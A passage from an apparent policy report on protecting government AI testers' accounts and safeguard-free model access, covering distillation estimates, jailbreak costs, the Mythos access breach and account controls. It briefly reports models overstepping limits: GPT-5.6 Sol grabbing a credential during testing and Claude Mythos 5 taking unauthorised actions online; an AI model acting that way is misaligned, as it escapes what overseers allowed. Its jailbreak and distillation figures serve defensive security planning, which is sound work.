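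| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Query access gets a high rating for safety bypass because people find jailbreaks by sending requests. It gets a medium rating for model theft because of distillation. Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to a model's internals carries the most risk overall, and query access and evaluation results carry the least.

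That conclusion covers one kind of access at a time, but real grants combine several. Someone attacking a filter might have query access, evaluation results, some configuration details and a set of tools. If we take the highest rating in each column across those four rows, the grant rates high for safety bypass, accidental exposure and access persistence. So a grant can include two of the safest-looking rows and still have three high ratings.

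(The matrix has some gaps that look like oversights. It leaves credential compromise unrated for tools and connections, although Hurel and colleagues list it elsewhere in the same report as a risk of exactly that access, which includes login tokens.)

The ratings rest on expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues ran three online workshops between October and December 2025, consulted 39 experts in all, and combined their views with published research and incidents. They call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, though Hurel and colleagues say the report does not represent the company's views. Google itself grants this kind of access, so it has an interest in how risky people think such access is.

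The matrix has two bigger problems when applied to government testers. First, Hurel and colleagues considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and explicitly left out access by government regulators and law enforcement. A government tester is probably a more attractive target for foreign spies than a small evaluation company is, and it may have to share access with other agencies. Second, none of the categories fits an agency that uses its testing access for its own operations, unless the agency is counted as the adversary.

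The matrix also has no row for a safeguard-free variant that a tester reaches by sending requests, the kind of access at issue here. The query row assumes that an attacker still has to get past safeguards, so its high rating for safety bypass means little for a helpful-only model, which has none. By RUSI's definitions, weaponisation should move from medium to high for such a model, at least if its abilities are hard to get elsewhere. Accidental exposure should also rise from low, because the saved answers may be dangerous. Model theft could reasonably stay at medium, since copying a model takes about as many requests either way, but the copy would have learned from answers that the public version won't give.

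### How much a stolen account could produce

The matrix doesn't account for how long a thief has the access or how fast the account runs. A rough calculation is possible. Suppose a tester's account allows 100,000 output tokens a minute, and a thief uses it for 14 days before anyone notices. There are 20,160 minutes in 14 days, so the most the thief can collect is

100,000 × 20,160 ≈ 2 billion tokens.

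If the developer has raised the limit tenfold for the test, the figure is about 20 billion tokens. Both figures are upper bounds, because they assume that the thief uses the entire limit and the tester uses none of it. A thief who used only a tenth of the original limit to avoid detection would still get 200 million tokens.

Few people have published the size of a distillation dataset in tokens. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, used 9.7 million tokens of a stronger model's answers to improve open-weight models in one narrow area of chemistry. Anthropic counted exchanges instead, so the table uses a guess of 1,000 output tokens per exchange to compare its figures.

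| Dataset | Output tokens | Time at 100,000 a minute | Time at 1,000,000 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaunismaa and colleagues | 9.7 million | 97 minutes | 10 minutes |
| DeepSeek's campaign (150,000 exchanges) | 150 million | 25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Moonshot's campaign (3.4 million) | 3.4 billion | 24 days | 2.4 days |
| MiniMax's campaign (13 million) | 13 billion | 90 days | 9 days |

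At the lower limit, two weeks of undetected misuse would be enough to repeat DeepSeek's campaign 13 times, but would cover only about 60% of Moonshot's. At the higher limit, it would cover all three campaigns together. Moonshot and MiniMax targeted coding and tool use, where exchanges can be much longer than 1,000 tokens. If their exchanges averaged 4,000 tokens, matching their campaigns would take four times as long, and two weeks at the higher limit would no longer cover MiniMax's.

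A narrow copy needs far less than a general one, and this is where having no safeguards matters. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on a model's harmful answers closed 50.9% of the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one on harmful chemistry tasks, compared with 33.7% for training on answers that safeguards allow. Training on answers from a newer model with its safeguards on closed 71.1%, which suggests that a copier would gain more from early access to a stronger model than from the removal of safeguards on an older one. The comparison covers only eight tasks, with another model grading the answers, so it is weak evidence for other subjects.

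The developer can shrink these numbers by capping total tokens as well as speed. The biology test worked out earlier needs about 35,000 requests, or 35 million tokens at 1,000 each. If the account is capped there, a thief gets at most a fifty-eighth of the 2 billion, and the tester would notice part of the allowance disappearing. But 35 million tokens is still more than three times what Kaunismaa and colleagues used. A cap also doesn't prevent direct misuse, because a complete answer to one dangerous question may be only a few thousand tokens long, which a thief could get in a couple of seconds even at the lower limit.

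### Whether an attacker needs stolen access

Someone might object that securing testers' access protects very little. Attackers can jailbreak the public version of a model, and within months they can download an open-weight model that is about as good and remove its refusals. If so, stealing a tester's account takes a lot of effort to get something the attacker could get anyway.

There is good evidence that jailbreaks remain possible. Every system the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested by the end of 2025 was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI has since found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. It took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos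 in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. In February 2026, AISI also described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

But some models have become much harder to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours. The improvement depends on where a developer has invested, so it varies even within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, describes a model that took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests, and contrasts this with the other harmful categories.

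FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the most recent comparison across developers, puts a price on what an attacker would gain. In July 2026, the non-profit ran an automated toolkit against four models to look for jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
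| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; over $14,000 |

These are costs for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

The GPT-5.6 Sol result and AISI's experience can both be true, though they seem to conflict. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. AISI's specialists attacked pre-launch versions, while FAR.AI ran an automated search. OpenAI says it mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported. AISI's testers have also sometimes had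 inside information, so an outsider would probably need longer.

A stolen tester's account also has advantages over a jailbreak. A customer who uses a jailbreak may set off the developer's monitoring and lose the account, and the developer may fix the flaw at any time. A tester's account has no filters to trip, and the developer may have switched off bans for it. The thief doesn't have to find a jailbreak or keep replacing it. The model's answers may be no better than with a jailbreak, though, since Penligent reports that AISI's jailbreaks seemed to preserve GPT-5.6's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

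So the objection mostly holds for models with weak safeguards. Stealing a helpful-only version of Grok 4.5 in July 2026 would have saved an attacker $58, plus whatever the higher limits were worth. It also holds for well-resourced attackers who want a model that is already public, since a state hacking group can afford $14,000 and a few specialists. It fails for an unskilled attacker facing a well-defended model. Such a person is unlikely to steal the account but might buy access from whoever did. A market for this already exists, since the distillation campaigns went through services that resell access to Claude and other models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

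Open-weight models are the better argument that theft would gain an attacker little, because anyone who downloads one can keep it permanently and no developer can monitor its use. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An attacker willing to wait half a year can therefore use an open model instead of stealing access to a closed one, at least for hacking.

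This argument has two weaknesses. It doesn't apply to unreleased models, because the months are counted from release. The speed at which open models catch up may also depend partly on copying. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers it accuses of copying owe their rapid advances in significant part to abilities extracted from American models. The claim deserves some scepticism, because it helps to justify export controls that Anthropic has long supported. If it's even partly right, a tester's stolen account could be one way an open model catches up, and the lag can't be used as a reason to leave the account unprotected.

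A draft standard for rating jailbreaks offers a way to estimate what an attacker would gain from a particular model. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures. The most important is how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Zero means that it adds nothing to existing models and tools, and three means that the attacker gets roughly what a model without safeguards would give. The same jailbreak can score lower two years later if other tools have improved.

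A stolen account can be scored in the same way. A safeguard-free account would presumably score three when a tester first receives a new frontier model, and the score would gradually fall towards zero as open models catch up. The draft covers only cyber misuse, and the Forum advises against relying on it while it collects comments until 21 December 2026. But a developer could already apply the draft's questions to a grant of access, starting with what the cheapest alternative to the stolen account would be.

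### The leak of the NSA's hacking tools

Governments have lost dangerous tools before. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that researchers traced to the NSA. The first files appeared to date from 2013 or earlier, so the theft may have happened years before the public learned of it. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. The US and UK governments later blamed North Korea. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

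The NSA lost the tools, but the main victims were hospitals and companies that had nothing to do with them. Likewise, if someone stole a safeguard-free model, neither the tester nor the developer would be the main victim. The thief and the eventual user can also be different people. North Korea apparently didn't need to break into the NSA, because someone else had published the tools.

One important difference from EternalBlue is that a developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, whereas the NSA had no way to disable copies of its exploit. But switching off access would hardly have mattered if the account theft had gone unnoticed for as long as the theft of the NSA's files may have.

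If a thief uses a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to find flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them, those programs will still work after the developer switches off the model. As with EternalBlue, they work until the software's makers fix the flaws and users install the fixes. Unlike the thief of the NSA's tools, who got a fixed set, someone who steals an account can have new ones made for as long as it stays open. Records of cyber tests can also contain working exploits, so someone who steals a tester's transcripts may be in much the same position as the Shadow Brokers. The comparison also fits completely if the weights leave the developer's machines, because the developer can't switch off a stolen copy.

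### Which models, and for how long

How long a theft stays useful depends on what the thief took.

| What the attacker takes | Time needed | When it loses most of its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct use of a safeguard-free variant | Seconds for an answer, hours for an attack on a network | When the developer cancels the credential, except for saved answers and exploits |
| A narrow copy made by distillation | About 100 minutes at 100,000 tokens a minute | When open-weight models catch up |
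| Records of weaknesses | One download | When the developer fixes the flaws |
| A path into the developer's systems | Varies | When the developer closes it; for stolen weights, when open-weight models catch up |

Unreleased models with strong cyber or biological abilities are the most valuable to steal, because an attacker can't get the same abilities by jailbreaking a released model or downloading an open one. If a tester gets such a model a month before its release, and open models take four to seven months after release to match it, a stolen copy gives an attacker an advantage for five to eight months. The tester's live account is worth stealing for as long as the test lasts.

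Safeguard-free variants of released models with strong safeguards come next. They are worth stealing mainly for people who can't break the safeguards themselves, and again for about four to seven months. If anyone can jailbreak the released model for a few hundred dollars, or open models have already matched it, the safeguard-free variant adds little, and the raised limits and whatever else the login gives access to are larger concerns for the developer. Records can stay useful to an attacker for longer, because a weakness in one model's filters may still be there in its successor's.

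The four-to-seven-month lag applies to hacking. AISI's comparison didn't cover biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter, and where a software update can't make a correct answer stop working. The gap is also narrowing, while a few months' lead matters more than it did. AISI calls the progress in cyber abilities since April 2026 "striking" and sees no evidence that it will slow down. A developer that used the 2025 gap to decide how long to protect a model would now overestimate how long the model stays ahead, and could underestimate the damage someone could do with it in the first few weeks.

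## Issuing, protecting and withdrawing accounts

Stealing a tester's access seldom requires breaking into the developer's systems, because the developer's servers identify anyone who logs in to the tester's account as the tester.

A government institute might want eight accounts for the cyber-range test described earlier, on an unreleased model with its cyber filter off. Hurel and colleagues list controls that such accounts need, including hardware keys, automatic expiry and a search for dormant accounts. They make the developer responsible for the technical controls, and both sides responsible for the procedures and contract terms. They don't discuss how much each control burdens testers, which matters because staff who find a control unbearable will work around it, usually by sharing a login.

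### From the request to the first login

The institute should ask for one account for each of eight named people. If an account shows unusual activity, the developer knows whom to ask and can cancel that account without stopping the test. The drawback is that nobody can take over a sick colleague's run without an account of their own.

The developer then has to make sure that the people asking are the people named. An attacker's cheapest move is to write to the developer as a new member of the testing staff, or to tell the help desk that they have lost their key. The developer can block both by confirming each request with someone it already knows at the institute, on a phone number it already has. This takes perhaps a day per person. Replacing a lost key has to go through the same check, or it becomes the easy way in. (Whether the institute should trust the person is a matter for staff vetting.)

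Each person then registers a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer. The device creates a secret number that never leaves it. At each login, the developer's server sends a random challenge, the browser adds the website's address, and the device signs both with the secret number. If a tester tries to log in on a fake page, the signature covers that page's address and the real server rejects it. This stops phishing, and a stolen password is useless without the device. The highest of the three levels in NIST's login guidelines requires a secret number that can't be copied off its device.

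A hardware key can't stop someone from logging in and then letting a friend use the session, and it doesn't protect a computer that an intruder already controls. Testers need a spare key in case they lose one. Some secure buildings restrict USB devices, so the institute should check before the test starts that testers can use their keys there.

### What the developer checks on every request

After a tester logs in, the developer's system gives their computer a session token, a string of characters sent with each request so that the tester doesn't have to log in every time. Anyone who copies the token can use the model until the token expires. An API key, which developers issue to customers, works in much the same way but often lasts until somebody deletes it.

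If a session token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it from an account limited to 100,000 output tokens a minute can get at most 6 million output tokens, compared with the earlier estimate of 2 billion for two undetected weeks. Short-lived session tokens protect well against a single leak, such as a tester pasting one into a chat message, but do little against malware on the tester's computer that copies each new one.

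Short-lived tokens are awkward for long runs such as the cyber-range test, which needs up to 133,000 requests, because staff won't touch a hardware key every hour overnight. A common solution is to give the test machine its own secret, stored in a chip, which it uses to fetch a new token each hour. A named person should still own the machine's account. The secret also has to stay where the model's tools can't reach it, since GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a credential it found during AISI's testing.

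The developer can also tie the account to a known device and network. A simple way is to accept requests only from listed internet addresses, so that a token stolen from the institute doesn't work elsewhere. This is less useful if the whole department shares one address, because thousands of officials then use that address. A stronger method requires each request to include proof that it comes from a registered machine. With either method, testing staff can't work from home or a hotel, and the test stops if the institute changes its network without warning the developer.

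On each request, the server should check whether the account has permission to use the requested model, and refuse by default. Without this check, anyone with a login for one model could reach others by trying their names. If a permission covers only one checkpoint, testers lose access when the developer replaces that checkpoint halfway through the test. A permission that covers every checkpoint in one test, and nothing else, avoids this.

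Caps on spending and speed restrict what a thief can take, but the developer should set them for the whole team rather than for each account. The biology test worked out earlier needs about 35 million output tokens. If each of eight accounts may use that much, the team's limit is 280 million. With a shared cap, one tester's faulty script can use up everybody's allowance, so someone at the developer must be able to raise the cap at short notice, including at weekends.

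### Closing the account

Developers should give every account an end date when they create it, so that it closes automatically unless someone extends it. Otherwise, it stays open until somebody remembers to close it, and people are busiest with other things just after a test ends. An automatic end date will sometimes cut off a run that has overrun its schedule, but a warning a week ahead and a short extension form make that rare.

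Some accounts have to close sooner, because a tester leaves or moves to another job. The developer can't know this unless the institute tells it, so the contract should give the institute a deadline, such as the end of the person's last working day. Closing an account properly takes several actions:

1. Disable the login.
2. Cancel the session tokens, which in some systems keep working after the login stops.
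3. Delete any API keys the person created, and any machine account they owned.
4. Remove the person from shared folders, document stores and fine-tuning services.
5. Try to log in, and confirm that the attempt fails.

Once its access is removed, the institute cannot repeat a run if a reader later questions a published result. It can ask for new access for that purpose, which is safer than keeping the old accounts open in case they are needed.

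### The Claude Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at cyberattacks for general release. It gave a limited group of organisations access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people outside the programme had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

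Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the main passages of Bloomberg's report, which relied on documents and one unnamed person who feared reprisal. The group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members look for information about unreleased models. One of the group already had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company that had hired them as a contractor to evaluate those models. The group then guessed the new model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models.

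The format had leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool. One group of hackers compromised the tool, and another used it to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. A flaw in LiteLLM thus helped strangers find an Anthropic model, although neither attack targeted Anthropic.

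The same source said the group asked for harmless things such as simple websites, and avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed much less. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had detected no breach beyond that environment and no harm to its own systems. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access.

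*Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but they don't support its claim about harmless websites, because people who had run cyberattacks would have said the same. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, so the account of how the group got in still comes mostly from one person.

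If that account is right, the missing control was a separate permission for each model. The contractor's login was genuine, and a system somewhere between the vendor and Anthropic accepted it for a model the contractor wasn't allowed to use. A hardware key wouldn't have helped if the contractor logged in willingly. Tying the account to a known device would have helped only if the others connected from their own computers. Filters and caps would have caught nothing, since the group deliberately made small, harmless requests. Someone comparing the accounts that had used the model with a list of those allowed to use it could have spotted the group on the first day.

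### What the case means for government accounts

The contractor worked for a private company, and no government tester was involved. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that CAISI and the NSA had access to Mythos at the time, but nothing suggests that the group used a government account or the same vendor environment as the agencies.

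Some of the case still applies to government institutes. The server that decides whether an account may use a model belongs to the developer or its vendor, so an institute would depend on that server even if its own security were perfect. An institute can easily test whether the server enforces its limits by asking the developer for the name of a model outside its grant and trying to use it. Governments also bring in outsiders, such as the independent experts whom the EU AI Office can appoint, and an account held by such an expert is much like the contractor's.

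The motives in this case are a less reliable guide to the threat government testers face. These were hobbyists who wanted to play with a new model and then showed a reporter. A foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet, so a theft from a government tester might never become public.

There doesn't seem to be any public report of someone stealing a government tester's account. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that a widely circulated claim in June 2026, that Mythos had breached the NSA's classified systems, misread Senator Mark Warner's description of an authorised exercise in which the model attacked government networks. The incident AISI reported in August wasn't a theft either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own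 testing. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic attributes this incident and the ones it reported in July to a failure of operational security and to the model's willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that testers' accounts are safe. The Mythos group's access became public two weeks after it began, because somebody talked to a journalist.

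### Two thefts of US government access

Governments have lost control of other kinds of access, and two recent American cases show how a thief can bypass good account controls.

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, all Microsoft customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, published its findings in 2024. The victims included the US ambassador to China and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes CAISI. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

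The attackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token signed with a secret key, and from then on it checks only the signature. Anyone who holds the key can therefore make a valid token for any user without that user's password or hardware key. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, tokens signed with the consumer key also gave access to the email of government departments.

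The Board found that Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021. Microsoft had replaced such keys by hand but stopped after the process caused a large outage. Microsoft never established how the intruders got the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion itself, through an alert it had built on detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for at the time.

Commerce set up CAISI's predecessor only later that year, so the thieves found no model access in those mailboxes, but they would now. A tester's mailbox probably contains draft findings, the names of the account holders and messages from the developer, which is most of what an impostor needs to pass the identity check. If the developer also lets testing staff log in through their department's cloud account, a stolen signing key gives a thief direct access to the model.

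The second theft went through a supplier. On 8 December 2024 BeyondTrust, which sells remote technical support software, told the US Treasury that someone had obtained a key that secured its service. The Treasury told the Senate Banking Committee in a letter on 30 December that the intruder could use the key to override the service's security, take remote control of some Treasury employees' computers and read unclassified documents on them. The Treasury attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group and took the service offline.

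An intruder who did this to a tester would control the tester's own computer in the tester's office. The developer would see the expected device and network, and a valid session if the tester had already logged in. The institute can't prevent its suppliers from losing keys, but it can keep remote-support software off the machines that testing staff use to reach a safeguard-free variant. Staff would then get slower help when those machines break.

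| Case | What the intruders had | Controls that wouldn't have helped | What would probably have stopped them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 (as Bloomberg's source tells it) | A contractor's genuine access and a guessed address | Caps; a hardware key, if the contractor logged in willingly | Permission per model |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | A signing key that could forge anyone's login | Named users, hardware keys | Retiring the signing key on time |
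| US Treasury, 2024 | A supplier's key to remote-support software | Hardware keys, known device and network | No remote-support software on sensitive machines |

### How the number of accounts changes the risk

Each extra account gives an attacker another chance. If each of n accounts has probability p of being compromised during a test, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gave the number of attempts a tester needs to see a rare ability.

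| Accounts | p = 1% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 7.7% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 63.3% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 63.2% |

The 1% is illustrative because nobody seems to have published a measured rate for testers' accounts. The comparison between rows is more useful than any single figure. Cutting a team from 40 accounts to eight lowers the overall risk more than halving the risk of each account does. It costs no money, but the work takes longer if eight people then have to do the work of 40.

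The bottom row roughly matches Project Glasswing, which started with about 50 organisations and had grown to roughly 200 by late May, according to IBTimes UK. David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, guessed that thousands of people had access at the start and thought a leak was nearly inevitable. Even if 1,000 people are each so careful that their own account has only a one-in-a-thousand risk of being compromised, at least one account will probably be compromised.

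The formula assumes that accounts are compromised independently, but testers use the same kind of laptop on the same network and open the same phishing emails. Suppose half of each account's 1% risk comes from something the whole team shares, such as the login system, and half from the person's own mistakes. For 40 accounts, the chance of losing at least one falls from 33% to about 19%, but in one test in 200 the attacker now gets all 40 at once, which would practically never happen if the accounts were independent. The 2023 Microsoft intrusion was a shared failure of this kind. Having fewer accounts hardly reduces the risk of a shared failure, so the institute has to protect the login system separately.

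### Shared keys and forgotten accounts

If a team of eight shares a single key, the chance of theft is about as high as the 7.7% for eight separate accounts. The 1% figure for one account does not apply, because the shared key is stored in eight places and a thief can take it from any of them. The chance is probably higher than 7.7%, because people copy a shared key into scripts, chat messages and notes for new colleagues.

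A shared key also weakens the other controls. If eight testers share one, the developer sees a single user and can't tell a thief's requests from a tester's. The key can't depend on one person's hardware device, and the list of known devices has to include all eight computers. Someone who leaves the team still knows the key, and cutting them off means replacing it for everybody in the middle of a test, so the team puts it off. Cancelling a stolen key stops the whole test, which gives people a reason to wait until they're sure it was stolen.

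The risk from a forgotten account grows the longer it stays open. If the eight accounts from the earlier example each carry a 1% risk of loss per month, the chance of losing at least one is 7.7% over a one-month test and 62% if nobody closes them for a year. The yearly figure is probably too low, because a tester may notice during a test that part of the allowance has gone, but nobody checks the allowance after the test ends.

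An account left open after it is no longer needed keeps its lifted filters, raised limit and exemption from bans, and there may be nobody left at the institute who remembers what it was for. Microsoft's signing key similarly kept working for two years after the company should have retired it.

Hurel and colleagues illustrate this risk with an Anthropic contractor that left a folder publicly accessible, containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. The example fits poorly because it concerns a badly configured folder rather than an account, and there is no evidence that anyone misused it. Good public examples are scarce. Their remedy is still sensible, which is for the contract to require both sides to look for dormant evaluation accounts. A monthly list of every open account, with its owner and last use, would be enough, as long as the developer closes any account that the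 institute doesn't claim.

### Cutting off access in a hurry

Sometimes a developer has to withdraw access within hours. Anthropic did so at least twice in 2026, both times because the US government told it to.

US officials were worried about alleged ties to China at SK Telecom, a South Korean company that had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic cut the company off as soon as the White House told it to, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which cites WIRED. SK Telecom denied the ties. Closing a single customer's accounts is relatively easy if the developer knows which accounts belong to that customer.

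The order of 12 June was harder to carry out. It required Anthropic to suspend the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Few account systems record the nationality of everyone who can log in, and a developer without this information can obey such an order only by cutting off far more people than it covers. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic disabled commercial access within hours.

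The cut-off was also uneven. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported a week later that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, still had the preview version, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. There may have been good legal reasons for the difference. But a developer responding to a theft would have to make sure the thief couldn't still use an older version, because cancelling access to one version of a model doesn't cancel access to the others.

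A government tester can suddenly lose its access without doing anything wrong. An institute outside the United States should save its results as it goes and schedule its most important runs in the first days of a test.

The developer should rehearse withdrawing an account. In the first week of a test, the institute phones without warning to report one account as stolen, and the two sides measure how long it takes for the server to start refusing that account's requests. At 100,000 output tokens a minute, each hour of delay gives a thief up to 6 million more tokens. If the institute reports a theft at six on Friday evening and nobody at the developer acts until six on Monday morning, the thief could take up to 360 million, more than twice the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's whole distillation campaign. The institute should also be able to cancel its own accounts without waiting for the developer,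 since an attacker who gained that ability could only interrupt the test.

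## Building a test environment that contains the model and the data

Account controls keep unauthorised people from using a tester's model. They don't limit what the model does once an authorised tester has started it, and they don't protect the records a test produces.

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a tester connects it to tools, programs that run the commands the model writes and send back the results. As a precaution, testers usually run those commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes. The model can therefore run on the developer's servers while its commands run on a government machine in another country. Each result goes back to the model as part of the next request, so whoever runs the model receives the contents of every file the model opens.

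### Four places to run a test

The quickest option is to give testers access through the developer's customer interface, with special settings on the testers' accounts. The weights don't have to move. But the same permission system then controls access to both the safeguard-free model and the public product, so one mistake in that system can give customers access to the safeguard-free model, much as a contractor's login reportedly gave strangers access to Claude Mythos Preview.

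A dedicated endpoint is a separate address, with its own servers, that the developer sets up for one tester. It can refuse any connection from outside the tester's network, and the developer can delete all of it when the test ends. The developer pays for hardware that stands idle when the testers aren't working. The testers also have to check that the endpoint behaves like the product, because the developer configured it separately.

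If the tester runs the model on its own network or a classified one, the developer sends the weights there. This hides the test questions from the developer, which matters when they contain secrets such as details of real weapons or flaws in government systems. But the developer loses the controls it has when it hosts the model, and the tester needs enough specialised hardware to run a frontier model and has to guard it.

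Testers can also work in a room at the developer's site, where the developer may show them more than it would send out. But the developer controls the building and the computers, so the testers have to assume that it can read their questions. If those questions later end up in training data, the test is useless for the next model.

| Place | Who can see the prompts | Who could steal what | How a failure spreads |
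| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary interface | Developer and tester | An outsider with the tester's login gets answers; the developer's staff could copy the questions | Through the permission system to customers' accounts |
| Dedicated endpoint | Developer and tester | The same, but the outsider also has to get onto the tester's network | Stays with one tester, unless the endpoint connects to the developer's internal systems |
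| Tester's own or classified network | Tester only | Testing staff or an intruder could copy the weights | Copies can spread permanently |
| Room at the developer | Developer and tester | The developer's staff could copy the questions; testers could carry out what they have seen | Into the developer's own systems |

A dedicated endpoint seems the best default. It costs more than the ordinary interface, but it keeps the most dangerous version of the model separate from millions of customers, and the developer can still shut it down in minutes. Moving the weights makes sense only if a leak of the test questions would do more harm than a leak of the model, and few tests meet that condition. The location doesn't determine what the agent's tools can reach, so an agent with an open internet connection can attack outside systems from any of the four locations.

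### Hiding the prompts from the developer and the weights from the tester

Confidential computing could ease the choice between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. It relies on processors that can protect a running program from the owner of the machine. A test would work like this:

1. The processor encrypts the part of memory that the program uses, so even the machine's administrator can't read it.
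2. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of its code and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer and the tester each check the signature, and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they both inspected beforehand. Engineers call this remote attestation.
4. If everything matches, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights, and the tester sends prompts in a form that only the protected program can read.
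5. The program runs the model and gives each side only what they agreed on. The tester might get the answers and the developer a count of tokens.

Running the model inside a program protected by the chip hides the prompts from the developer if the machines are the developer's, and the weights from the tester if they are the tester's. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and read the program carefully, because a genuine chip will run a program that copies every prompt into a log. The developer also can no longer see misuse. It could put a monitor inside the protected program, but then the tester has to inspect the monitor too.

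Companies already use this technique, or similar ones, to hide customers' prompts. WhatsApp's Private Processing is meant to let AI features work on messages without Meta reading them, and Apple built a similar service for requests that an iPhone can't handle itself. The technique has been used much less often to hide a model from its tester. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI, but it used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret model. There seems to be no public report of a government running a full capability test on a frontier model in this way.

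Confidential computing is also weakest when the tester hosts the model, which is when a developer would need it most. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and so recover the secret keys used for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a tester hosting the model has. Confidential computing on the tester's premises therefore protects better against a network intruder than against the tester. It is more useful when the developer hosts the model and the tester wants to keep its questions private, although the developer then has the physical access.

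### Which of RAND's security levels fit

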